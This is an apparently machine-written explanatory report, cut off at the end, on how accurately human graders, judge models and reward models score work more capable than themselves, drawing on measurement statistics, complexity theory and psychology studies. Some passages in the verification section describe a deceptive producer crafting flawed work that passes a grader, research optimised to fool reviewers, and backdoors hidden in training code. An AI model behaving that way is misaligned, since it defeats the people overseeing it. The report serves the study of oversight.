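# How Reliably Graders and Reward Models Judge Work Beyond Their Own Ability

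## What it means to grade work one could not produce

Grading means giving a piece of work a score, a verdict or a place in a ranking. The grader usually knows more than the person who did the work, as when a teacher marks a pupil's essay, but sometimes the grader knows less. Suppose a first-year student has to mark final-year physics exams that he would fail himself. With an answer key, he can mark the numerical questions quite well. Without one, he can still check some of the algebra, notice when an answer contradicts itself, and reject a negative mass. Beyond that, he has to judge by how orderly and confident the page looks. He will pass some wrong answers, and he will mark some right ones wrong because they use a method he has never seen. His marks still carry some information. How much they carry, and in which direction they err, has become a practical question in artificial intelligence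 (AI).

In this report, the grader is the person or model that scores or ranks an output, and the producer is the person or model that made it. The capability gap is the difference between their success rates when each attempts the graded task.

The student's situation arises at several points in a language model's development and use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those choices. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Sometimes developers use feedback from one language model, instead of from people, to train another. Grading also affects what the public hears about a finished model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and when the answer is an essay or a spreadsheet, a person or a model has to judge it. Leaderboards rank models by such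 scores or by votes. On Chatbot Arena, described in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a visitor puts one question to two unnamed models, votes for the better reply, and only then learns which models they were.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that people most want cheap grading for newly released models, which are probably better than their graders in at least some ways.

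### Graders and forms of grading

Human graders range from crowdworkers to specialists. GDPval, a benchmark of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, uses specialists. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, an expert in the field sees the task and ranks two unlabelled files, one from a model and one from a human professional.

A judge model is a language model prompted or trained to grade outputs, in words or with a bare verdict. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which describes how the company compares language models, names a judge model for many of its tests. For HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, the judge is GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025 and scores every reply, including those from newer models.

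A reward model gives only a number, which developers use as the target when they train another model. Its mistakes can do more harm because training pushes the other model towards whatever the reward model overrates. Whether a model is a judge model or a reward model depends on how developers use it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists supplying rewards during training as one use of judge models, along with measuring performance and labelling data.

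Grading tasks also differ in form. A grader may score one output by itself or choose between two. Zheng and colleagues noted that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, but single scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes. A grader may also use a rubric, a list of specific requirements. The rubric's writer supplies part of the expertise, so the grader needs less. A physician who writes that a good reply must warn against aspirin has already made the medical judgement, and the grader only has to find the warning. A reference answer, a worked answer that the grader sees beside the output, supplies even more of the expertise. Some tests combine forms. For AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of multi-week office projects, Artificial Analysis uses both pass-or-fail rubric checks and pairwise choices about depth of analysis and quality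 of presentation.

### Unable to produce, to answer or to follow

Researchers often call a grader "weaker" than the producer and leave it there. The word covers several conditions, and they need not go together.

Work can be beyond a grader's ability in three ways. First, the grader may be unable to produce it. This alone may do little harm, since someone who has never held a violin can hear a wrong note. Second, the grader may be unable to answer the question the work addresses. On a multiple-choice test, this is the same as being unable to produce the work, because the answer is all the work there is. On longer tasks, the two can differ. A finance director who could not write the forty-page tax opinion she commissioned may still know whether the law allows the deduction. Third, the grader may be unable to follow the work even with all of it on the page, as when someone reads a proof line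 by line and cannot tell whether line six follows from line five.

A grader who marks work against his own answers can rank producers in exactly the wrong order if some of those answers are wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no questions when every producer is right wherever the grader is right. If the grader gets 70 of 100 questions right, a producer that gets those 70 and 10 others right will match him on the 70 and on the 20 that both get wrong, so he gives it 90. A better producer that gets 95 right will match him on the 70 and on only 5 others, so he gives it 75. The proof assumes that the grader only compares answers. A grader who also reads the reasoning might be persuaded to correct his mistakes or to make new ones.

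A grader can also misjudge answers to a question it can solve. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 misgraded an elementary maths question that it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was shown misled it. Whether a grader can follow the work also depends partly on how the producer writes, so developers can make work easier to follow without changing the grader. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes one such attempt, in which Kirchner and colleagues trained models to write solutions that a small verifier model could evaluate.

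The capability gap measures only whether the grader and the producer can do the task, which may be one reason findings conflict. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) cites two earlier studies. One reports a strong correlation between a model's ability to answer and its ability to judge, while the other argues that the two abilities do not necessarily correspond.

### Consistency and accuracy

If a student gives the same script 54 on Monday and 61 on Thursday, he is making random errors, which measurement theory treats as a failure of reliability. If he takes five points off for messy handwriting on both days, he is consistent but biased, and the theory treats this systematic error as a failure of validity. Chehbouni and colleagues apply this distinction to models used as judges. Reliability is much easier to check than validity because it only requires running the grader twice.

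Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had the judge model LLaMA-3-8B score 300 answers three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. It gave 97.3% of the answers the same score all three times. But its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters, where 1 would be a perfect match, and were 23 points too high on average. The study is small, and the answers came from GPT-2, an early model far weaker than the judge. So a judge can be consistent but inaccurate even when it is more capable than the model it grades.

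Statistics used to evaluate school tests can mislead in a similar way. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examines KR-20, which measures how closely scores on a test's items rise and fall together. On one bank of responses, KR-20 was 0.5223 for verdicts from the judge model Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.5231 for gold verdicts, which contain no scoring errors. KR-20 depends largely on the responses being graded, so it doesn't measure how often the judge is right.

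A grader's bias distorts rankings less than scores if it is consistent, but rankings become less reliable if the bias depends on whose work is being graded. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compares a consistent bias to a very strict teacher who marks everyone down but still puts the class in the right order. The study tested various graders on nine models' answers to trivia questions, including a simple rule that accepted any answer containing the exact text of the reference answer. The rule agreed with people only moderately on individual answers, but its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking.

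### Measuring a grader

Take work that is either correct or incorrect, and suppose each item has a gold label, a verdict that one can trust because it comes from an answer key, a test, a formal proof or qualified experts. Dorner and colleagues describe a grader facing a particular producer with three numbers:

- **b**, the true score, is the share of the producer's outputs that are correct.
- **p**, the true positive rate, is the share of correct outputs that the grader accepts.
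- **q**, the true negative rate, is the share of wrong outputs that the grader rejects.

The grader accepts a share bp of all outputs rightly and a share (1 − b)(1 − q) wrongly. The score it reports is the sum:

reported score = bp + (1 − b)(1 − q)

Judge bias is the reported score minus the true one:

judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

Here (1 − q)(1 − b) is credit for wrong answers that slipped through, and (1 − p)b is credit that the grader withheld from right ones. Agreement, the figure that people most often quote, is the share of verdicts that match the gold label:

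agreement = bp + (1 − b)q

The same arithmetic applies to pairwise choices, with b as the true share of comparisons in which people prefer one model's output. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the judge's raw win rate has the same bias.

Random errors do not cancel out here as they would in an average of numerical marks. A grader who gets a random tenth of verdicts wrong, on correct and incorrect work alike (p = q = 0.9), marks 74% of the work correct when the producer is right 80% of the time.

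Suppose a grader has p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, so it recognises 90% of good work but lets 40% of mistakes through. A producer that is right half the time scores 0.45 + 0.20, or 65%. A producer that is right 80% of the time scores 0.72 + 0.08, or 80%. The grader scores the better producer correctly but overrates the worse one by 15 points, so a true gap of 30 points shrinks to 15. The gap shrinks for any imperfect grader that does better than chance. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that fixed error rates raise scores when true accuracy is below (1 − q)/(2 − p − q) and lower them when it is above. For this grader, that point is 80%. If p and q are known and fixed, one can recover the true accuracy by algebra.

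But these rates may change. A better producer's remaining errors may be subtler, so that the grader catches only 30% of them. The score then rises to 86% without any further improvement in the work. Or the better producer may use methods the grader does not recognise, and p may fall instead.

| Case | b | p | q | Reported score | Judge bias (points) | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
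| Weaker producer | 50% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 65% | +15 | 75% | 0.50 |
| Stronger producer, same error rates | 80% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 80% | 0 | 84% | 0.50 |
| Stronger producer, subtler errors | 80% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 86% | +6 | 78% | 0.23 |
| Stronger producer, unfamiliar methods | 80% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 64% | −16 | 68% | 0.23 |

In the last row, the stronger producer scores below the weaker one. Agreement is a poor guide to these grading failures. It is higher for the producer with subtle errors (78%) than for the weaker producer (75%) because that producer makes fewer mistakes, even though the grader misses 70% of them.

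Cohen's kappa, the last column, corrects for that. It asks how far agreement exceeds what two graders would reach by chance if each handed out verdicts at random in their usual proportions:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two graders who each pass 95% of answers at random will agree 90.5% of the time, and *Rating Roulette* (2025) uses that figure to show that 90% agreement can be worse than chance. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judge models with human choices on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% agreement but a kappa of only 0.51. Chance agreement probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since 84.9% agreement on two evenly split labels would give a kappa of about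 0.70. The 84.9% also excludes pairs that people called a tie, while the kappa presumably includes them.

Kappa is more useful than raw agreement because it drops sharply when the grader starts missing errors, but it does not show whether scores are too high or too low. The last two rows of the table have the same kappa, yet one score is 6 points too high and the other is 16 points too low. High agreement does not determine the bias either. Dorner and colleagues prove that a grader with 90% agreement can still be biased by up to 10 points in either direction. Without further assumptions, one could therefore trust the order of two producers only if their true scores differed by more than 20 points, and leading models often differ by two or three.

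Bias against the producer also occurs in practice. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a judge model's marks for GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with those of human raters who had the official answers. The humans accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge accepted 62.1%, and they agreed on 88.3%. From the published counts, the judge passed 85% of the right answers (p = 0.85) and failed about 97% of the wrong ones (q ≈ 0.97). Some of the right answers it failed fitted the facts but were underspecified.

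Values of p and q like these apply to one grader judging one producer's work on one set of questions. A different producer can change both, and the rest of the subject depends on how they change as the producer becomes more capable than the grader.

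## Whether checking is easier than producing: the theoretical arguments

Checking work is often much easier than doing it, which is the main theoretical reason to think a grader could judge a producer far more capable than itself. Most people would need hours of trial division to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 62,615,533, but someone given 7,907 and 7,919 can check that answer with one multiplication.

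A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they differ, some problems have solutions that are quick to check even though no method finds them quickly in every case.

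### The optimistic argument

Jan Leike, who then led the alignment team at OpenAI, turned this into a general principle, "evaluation is easier than generation", in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and Leike hoped that AI systems would do most of it while people evaluated the results. The argument is that checking takes much less effort than producing on many tasks, so graders can recognise good work that they could not have done themselves. Developers can then train increasingly strong producers on the graders' verdicts.

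Leike's examples come from outside computer science. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play well, and buyers can compare smartphones that they could never build. Employers spend far less effort judging an employee's work than the employee spends doing it, and if their judgements were worthless, promotions would be random. By his figures, a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, and its reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Yet committees that reviewed the same submissions agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them.

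The 77% agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so two committees deciding at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and 77% agreement is a kappa of only about 0.39. The reviewers also write such papers themselves. Their 12 hours show that checking takes less time than producing at equal skill, but a weak grader can judge work beyond its ability only if checking takes less skill. The football spectators are better evidence for that, although they can judge much of the game from the scoreboard.

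Leike named some cases where checking is harder than producing. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is yours, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether a string of data is an encrypted dog. When he repeated these in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), a listener pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, since only the holder of a secret key can produce one and anyone can verify it. Leike was also unsure about code that is too dangerous to run, because rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a flaw someone has hidden in it.

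Jason Wei, an AI researcher, described more exactly where the principle holds. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, he proposed that AI becomes easier to train on a task in proportion to how easily one can verify solutions to it. A task is verifiable, in his sense, to the extent that it meets five conditions:

- Everyone agrees what good solutions are.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
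- One can check many solutions at the same time.
- The result of the check tracks the true quality of the solution closely.
- One can rank solutions by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

The fourth condition, that the check tracks true quality closely, assumes a grader with high true positive and true negative rates. Wei's law therefore describes what happens once someone has a good grader, and it gives no reason to think a weak grader will be good.

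Wei listed exceptions to the principle. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. He added that people can make a task easier to check by first writing, for instance, an answer key or a set of tests for a program.

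### Turning a checker into a producer, and back

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) worked out how producing answers relates to checking them when both abilities are perfect. An ideal producer always gives a correct answer, and an ideal checker always judges correctly whether a proposed answer is right.

A perfect checker can be used to produce correct answers by guessing at random until it accepts one. If there are S possible answers and A of them are correct, this takes S/A attempts on average. Producing is harder than checking because the search can take so many attempts. A four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations, so if 100 of them open it, guessing takes about 100 tries. If only one does, it takes about 10,000, or half that if no guess is repeated. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible strings of twenty letters,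 so finding a single correct one by guessing is hopeless.

With an imperfect checker, the search also finds wrong answers. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is correct, and the grader accepts every correct one and rejects 99% of the wrong ones. Out of a million proposals, it accepts 100 correct answers and about 10,000 wrong ones, so about 99% of what it accepts is wrong. A grader with the same error rates would look excellent on a set of answers that was half right and half wrong. The same problem can arise, less severely, whenever a developer generates many outputs and keeps the ones a grader rates highly.

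Conversely, a producer can be used to check an answer with a single call if the question has exactly one correct answer. One asks the producer for its own answer and compares the two. (If the answer can take several equivalent forms, one also needs a way to recognise them as the same.) For such questions, a perfect producer is also a perfect checker. But a grader whose own answer is wrong will reject a correct one because the two don't match. This is how Dorner and colleagues' reversed rankings arise.

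The shortcut also fails when many answers are correct, since an answer can differ from the producer's and still be right. Producing can then be easier than checking. Chandak and colleagues compare this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but drawing its exact edge may still take careful work. They give the example of producing two graphs (networks of points joined by lines) that differ in structure. Anyone can do this by drawing one graph with three lines and another with four, but deciding whether two arbitrary large graphs differ in structure is much harder. (The paper calls this check NP-hard, which nobody has proved, though no known polynomial-time method works for all graphs.) Checking can still be easy when many answers are correct. For example, half of all whole numbers are odd, and one can check whether a number is odd by looking at its last digit.

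Essays, programs and plans nearly always have many acceptable versions, so for most work that needs a grader, there is no general guarantee that checking is easier than producing.

### Learning to check

Real graders have to learn their job, and one might suspect that a model cannot learn to check a kind of work without also learning to produce it. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved that it can. They studied a grader that is also a producer. Any language model can serve as an implicit reward model if one scores an answer by how much more probable the answer has become during training:

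reward = β ln(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

Here π is the probability that the trained model gives the answer, π₀ is the probability before training, and β is a fixed positive number. Because the score depends on the change in probability, an answer can score very highly even if the model almost never gives it.

Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model can learn to score every correct answer higher than every wrong one by at least δ, even if training multiplies its chance of producing a correct answer by no more than exp(δ/β). If δ equals β, that factor is about 2.7. A model that initially produced a correct answer once in a billion attempts could therefore become a flawless grader and still answer correctly fewer than three times in a billion.

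They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route only requires following it, but no known method finds one quickly in every network. The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on descriptions of networks, each paired with one correct route and one ordering of the points that was not a valid route. On new networks, the implicit reward model scored the correct route higher 99.3% of the time. An ordinary reward model, which adds a separate scoring component to the language model, did so 98.0% of the time. When the researchers used the implicit reward model to generate routes, it produced no correct ones, even for the networks it had trained on.

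So a model that cannot do a task at all may still grade attempts at it almost perfectly. The theorem shows only that such graders can exist, and training might not produce them on other tasks. The experiment also favored the grader, because the criterion was fixed, each training pair had a gold label, and no producer had been trying to find wrong routes that the grader would accept.

Whether checking is easier than producing may depend heavily on having labelled wrong answers. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) considers a learner that sees an endless stream of correct sentences from an unknown language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had proved that such a learner can always reach a point after which every new sentence it generates is correct. The 2025 paper proves that learning to detect incorrect sentences from the same stream is as hard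 as identifying the language exactly, which is impossible for many collections of languages. The producer has the easier job because it can keep to safe sentences, while the detector has to judge any sentence it is given. But if the learner also sees wrong sentences labelled as wrong, detection is always possible.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that generating valid outputs is "in some sense harder" than saying whether an output is valid, because a producer implicitly has to judge whether each candidate is valid. But this producer is a language model trained to reproduce the whole range of its training text, so it can't keep to safe sentences such as "I don't know", which the paper points out would avoid all errors. In *PAC Learning to Sample*, Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026) also require the producer to cover the whole range, by learning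 from valid examples to output all valid strings about equally often. Assuming that a certain kind of secure digital signature exists, they construct problems on which efficient algorithms can learn from labelled examples to classify strings as valid or invalid, but no efficient algorithm can learn to produce the valid ones in this way.

The results differ mainly in how much choice the producer has. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) makes this point about grammars. Generating a grammatical sentence is trivial when any will do, but generating one with a particular meaning and style can be at least as hard as analysing a sentence.

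### Halting programs and hidden flaws

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that checking a solution is not always easier than producing one. He says the opposite intuition comes from problems in NP, which are by definition problems whose solutions are easy to check, so they are not evidence about problems in general. His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually halts. Producing one is easy, since a single line that prints "hello" is enough, but no algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts.

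One commenter replied that the grader can reject work that is too hard to check. If the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall, checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments. But the grader can ask for a taller pile, and anyone can make one of twelve inches. In the same way, he can send back any program if he can't tell that it will halt. Another commenter suggested that the producer attach a proof that the program halts, and that the grader return any proof he finds too hard. The producer then has to supply evidence with the answer, as in NP.

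This is a good reply if one needs only a single piece of work that one can trust. But a grader who rejects whatever he can't follow also rejects correct work that uses methods he doesn't know, which is a problem if he is ranking producers or rewarding them during training.

A rejoinder in the same thread concerned producers who want to deceive. Such a producer will avoid anything that looks borderline and search for work that looks clearly fine but isn't. It needs only one flaw that the grader misses, while the grader has to rule out every possible flaw. That is why writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's software is secure. Reviewing papers seems easy, according to the same rejoinder, only because reviewers don't have to catch everything. If missing an error meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. (Nobody would feel competent to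 write papers on those terms either, came the answer, and a fair chance of catching bad work may be all that delegation requires.)

Showing an input that triggers a bug proves that a program has one, but there is usually no comparably short proof that it has none. Leike relied on this when he argued that a second model could point out possible bugs to a human grader, since confirming a bug is much easier than finding it. One commenter on Wentworth's post had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and reported that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Procedures such as debate try to exploit this. But another commenter objected that a grader who confirms one flaw after another still doesn't know whether any remain.

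A producer can also get bad work past a grader without intending to. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike's earlier proposal, argued that if developers optimise for research that looks promising to a reviewer, they also reward research that fools the reviewer. As with the imperfect checker, if there are enough proposals to choose from, the accepted ones can be mostly mistakes even though nobody was trying to cheat. A reply to the comment said it was very unclear how big a problem this is for alignment research, and the theory provides no estimate either.

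### Kempe's proof

Mathematical proof should be the best case for the argument that checking is easier than producing, but even there an error can go unnoticed for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour. Mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found the mistake in 1890.

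Kempe removed a country with at most five neighbours, coloured the rest of the map, and put the country back. Every map has such a country. If its neighbours used all four colours, he freed one by swapping two colours along a connected chain of countries. With five neighbours he sometimes needed two such swaps, and he assumed he could make both. Heawood drew a map on which either swap works alone, but making both gives two neighbouring countries the same colour.

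Kempe's readers had a fixed criterion, plenty of time and an honest author, and many were capable mathematicians. But a published proof leaves small steps for the reader to fill in, and they presumably filled in the faulty one just as Kempe had. The comparison with NP fits only a formal proof, which spells out every inference so that a machine can check it. Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner completed such a proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005. The theorem is true (Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it with a computer's help in 1976), so a grader who looked only at Kempe's conclusion would have given him full marks.

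Once Heawood had drawn his map, anyone could follow the two swaps and see that they interfered with each other. This supports the claim that flaws are easy to confirm once someone points them out, but it also shows how long people can take to find one. Kempe's proof is famous because such cases are unusual, so it provides little evidence of how often mathematicians accept a bad proof.

### A proof, a program, an essay and a research plan

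The argument that checking is easier than producing holds only if the criterion is fixed, the grader has enough time to apply it, and the producer isn't trying to deceive the grader. How safely we can assume these conditions depends on the kind of work.

A proof-checking program will reject a false step in a formal proof whoever wrote it, so the producer's honesty hardly matters. The grader still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Checking a proof in ordinary prose takes more time and more trust, but there is some evidence that it is still easier than producing one. The models in *Hard2Verify* (2025) judged the steps of their own solutions to difficult maths problems more accurately than they had produced them.

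The criterion for judging a program is only as good as the specification and the tests. Running the program can quickly reveal an honest programmer's mistakes, at least on the inputs one thinks to try, but a dishonest programmer can write code that passes all the tests and misbehaves on some other input. Leike gave the example of planting a backdoor in an AI model purely by controlling the randomness used in its training. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick would see nothing wrong with the training code, however long he looked.

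No single criterion determines whether an essay is good. Its facts are right or wrong, but people will disagree about whether it is insightful, and a grader may not know enough to notice what it leaves out. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that researchers use the term "generation–verification gap" for several different things. Recognising a fact is easier than recalling it, checking a computation can be easier than doing it, and preferring the better of two pieces of writing is easier than writing that well. The NP argument is about computations, so if a model can tell when prose is better than its own, that ability needs another explanation.

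In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research has what he calls a "number go up" quality. If a plan promises to make a model better at predicting text, for example, people can carry it out and measure the error. Ordinary science, such as most biology, takes more judgement, because someone has to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. But later experiments can expose a bad interpretation, and Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record here. Conceptual research, which includes philosophy and futurism, lacks this kind of correction, so people have to judge it by thinking and arguing. He considers the human record on this work weak, because disagreements persist for so long.

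An overall strategy for making future AI systems safe is largely conceptual in this sense, at least until someone can test parts of it. Leike did not claim to have shown that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce, but he warned that if it isn't, purely human research is in trouble too, because a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else. Carlsmith thinks AI research differs from human research here, because researchers usually have good reason to believe that a colleague was trying to get the work right and may have much less reason to believe this of an AI system. In that case, they would have to rely more heavily on the work itself. He is most hopeful about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, and he would have AI systems do a great deal of it first, partly to find better ways of evaluating conceptual research.

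### What theory can settle about actual graders

The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment shows that a grader can check work without being able to do it, but checking isn't always easier than producing, as the halting program shows.

Complexity theory can't predict how accurate a particular grader will be. It mostly describes the hardest cases of a problem as its size grows without limit, while a grader faces particular tasks of limited size, which may be much easier than the worst case or too long for the grader to read. Results about what is possible in the limit are even further from practice. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that a learner can always eventually generate only correct sentences. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) asked how many examples this would take and found that learning was already infeasible for regular languages, one of the simplest classes of language.

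We also can't infer from these theorems which mistakes a better producer will make, so we can't infer whether the grader's true negative rate will fall, hold steady or rise. To find out, we have to measure that rate on real graders and real work.

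## Psychology experiments on people judging the more skilled

Psychologists and teachers have measured how well people grade work better than their own, and their results seem to conflict. Students who were poor at grammar graded other students' grammar tests inaccurately, but crowds with no medical training have rated surgeons much as other surgeons did.

### Grading a grammar test

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a 20-question grammar test. Each question showed a sentence with part of it underlined, and the student decided whether that part was correct or which of four rewordings should replace it. Four to six weeks later, the researchers invited back 17 students from the lowest-scoring quarter, who had averaged 9.2 correct answers, and 19 from the highest, who had averaged 16.4. All of them came, and each received five classmates'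 tests, whose scores had the same average and spread as the whole class's, and estimated how many answers each classmate had got right.

The high scorers graded better. Their grades had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the low scorers. The high scorers were off by 1.8 questions per test and the low scorers by 3.5. Both differences were statistically significant, but only modestly so, as expected with 36 graders and five tests each.

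The low scorers' grades therefore gave some indication of who had done better, but they were inaccurate estimates of the test scores. Judging from the published averages, a typical student's score was about two questions away from the class average of 13.3, so a grader who gave every test a 13 would also have been off by about two questions. That is much more accurate than the low scorers were, and nearly as accurate as the high scorers. The paper doesn't report whether the low scorers' grades were too high or too low.

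After grading, the students saw their own tests again and re-rated themselves. The high scorers had underestimated their rank in the class, and they now raised their estimates. The low scorers did not lower their self-ratings, even though most of the tests they had just looked at were better than their own. Their ratings rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

Much of this may be because each test question had one correct answer, so a student could grade classmates' answers by comparing them with his own, as the graders do in Dorner and colleagues' proof. A student who graded this way would give his own test a perfect score, so he couldn't learn from seeing better tests that his was worse.

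Kruger and Dunning expected the problem to be smaller where performance depends on more than knowledge. Basketball coaches understand the game without being able to dunk, and art appraisers can evaluate calligraphy without having the steady hand to produce it.

### The Cassandra quandary

In the review chapter *On Identifying Human Capital* (2015), Dunning argued that the most skilled people are especially hard to recognise. He called this the problem of the "flawed evaluator". People who judge expertise usually have gaps in their own, so they overlook the best people and ideas around them. He added that an organisation can go wrong by following the majority when too few of its members can identify the best idea.

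The title of the paper devoted to this claim refers to the "Cassandra quandary", after the Trojan prophet whose true warnings nobody believed. Dunning's *Vita*, dated August 2025, still listed that paper as in preparation, along with one by Han and Dunning on who can tell good advice from bad. The 2015 chapter is a selective review that mostly covers research building on the 1999 paper. The claim is plausible, and it follows directly if people grade against their own answers, but it has less published evidence than the 1999 study's simpler finding that low scorers grade worse.

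### Is the effect a statistical artefact?

The 1999 paper is famous for a different result, now called the Dunning–Kruger effect. On the grammar test, the lowest-scoring quarter ranked around the 10th percentile, meaning they scored higher than about 10% of the class, but they put themselves at the 61st. The highest-scoring quarter ranked around the 89th percentile and put themselves at the 70th.

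Critics, beginning with the psychologists Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller in 2002, have argued that much of this pattern can arise statistically, even if unskilled people are no worse than others at judging themselves. Suppose every student had guessed the 68th percentile, which was the average guess. The lowest quarter would then have overestimated themselves by 58 points and the highest quarter underestimated themselves by 21, compared with 51 and 19 in the real data. So the pattern requires only that most people think they are somewhat above average and that nobody knows their own rank very well.

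Noise in the test exaggerates the pattern further. Some students land in the lowest quarter because they had a bad day, and their opinion of their usual ability may be quite accurate. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which people picked for an extreme score on one measure tend to be less extreme on another. The results also look less dramatic in raw scores. Scientific American points out that on a logic test from the same paper, the lowest quarter got about 10 of 20 questions right and the highest got about 17, while both groups guessed they had got about 14 right.

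Kruger and Dunning gave 140 students ten logic puzzles that all relied on the same principle, then gave a random half of the students about ten minutes of training in it. Everyone then marked each of their own answers right or wrong. Among students in the lowest quarter, who had solved 0.3 puzzles on average, those with training marked 9.3 of their ten answers correctly and those without it marked 3.5. The trained students also lowered their estimates of how many they had solved, from 5.3 to 1.0. Regression to the mean, which critics later proposed as an explanation for Kruger and Dunning's findings, can't explain the difference between the two groups, because the training came after the test and was assigned at random.

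Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues found in *Why the Unskilled Are Unaware* that poor performers still overestimated themselves in real-world settings and when they had incentives to be accurate. But when economists used students' first-year grades to correct for the noise in a single exam, this overestimation shrank considerably, though it did not disappear.

The objection hardly applies to grading other people. In self-assessment, a person's estimate is compared with the same score that put him in the lowest quarter, so bad luck on the test both puts him in that group and makes him look overconfident. In the grading study, a student's own score only decided his group, and the researchers measured his accuracy weeks later on other people's tests. If some of the 17 low scorers had been unlucky on their own test, they would have graded better than their scores suggested, which would have narrowed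 the gap between the groups. It also doesn't matter if the test measured grammar poorly, because the graders only had to estimate the number of correct answers.

Students who hurried through the test for course credit may have hurried through the grading too, so carelessness may explain some of the difference between the groups.

### Crowds rating surgeons

The gap in skill between a surgeon and a random internet user is far larger than the gap between two Cornell students. In *Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skills*, Chen, White and colleagues (2014) showed surgeons and members of the public a short video of someone practising stitches with a surgical robot. Both groups graded it on three items from an established rubric: depth perception, use of both hands, and efficiency. Each item is scored from 1 to 5, with descriptions of what to look for. For example, a low score for depth perception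 means that the instruments keep overshooting their target.

Ten experienced surgeons gave the video an average score of 12.11 on this scale of 3 to 15. The average was 12.21 among 501 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 12.06 among 110 Facebook users. The Mechanical Turk ratings took a day to collect, and the surgeons' took 24 days.

Individual workers were much less accurate than their average. Based on the published margins of error, the standard deviation was roughly 2.5 points for the workers' ratings and about 1.5 for the surgeons'. The workers' errors were large but cancelled out because they fell on both sides of the surgeons' average. The study also used only one video, so a crowd that gave every surgeon a 12 would have done just as well. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that they had not yet shown that crowds could distinguish levels of skill.

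*Measuring to Improve* (Ghani, Miller and colleagues, 2016) provides better evidence on that point. The study used clips of 12 surgeons removing prostates from real patients, and the crowd's average ratings correlated at just under 0.8 with those of other surgeons. Because these are averages over many raters, the correlation is weak evidence about any single rater.

Both studies use surgeons' ratings as the gold labels, and there is some reason to trust them. Birkmeyer and colleagues (2013) had surgeons rate videos of weight-loss operations by 20 of their peers. Patients of the lowest-rated quarter had complications 14.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter. But a video of someone's hands shows only part of what makes a good surgeon. A layperson can see an instrument miss its target, but probably couldn't tell from the video whether the patient should have had the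 operation.

### Students grading students

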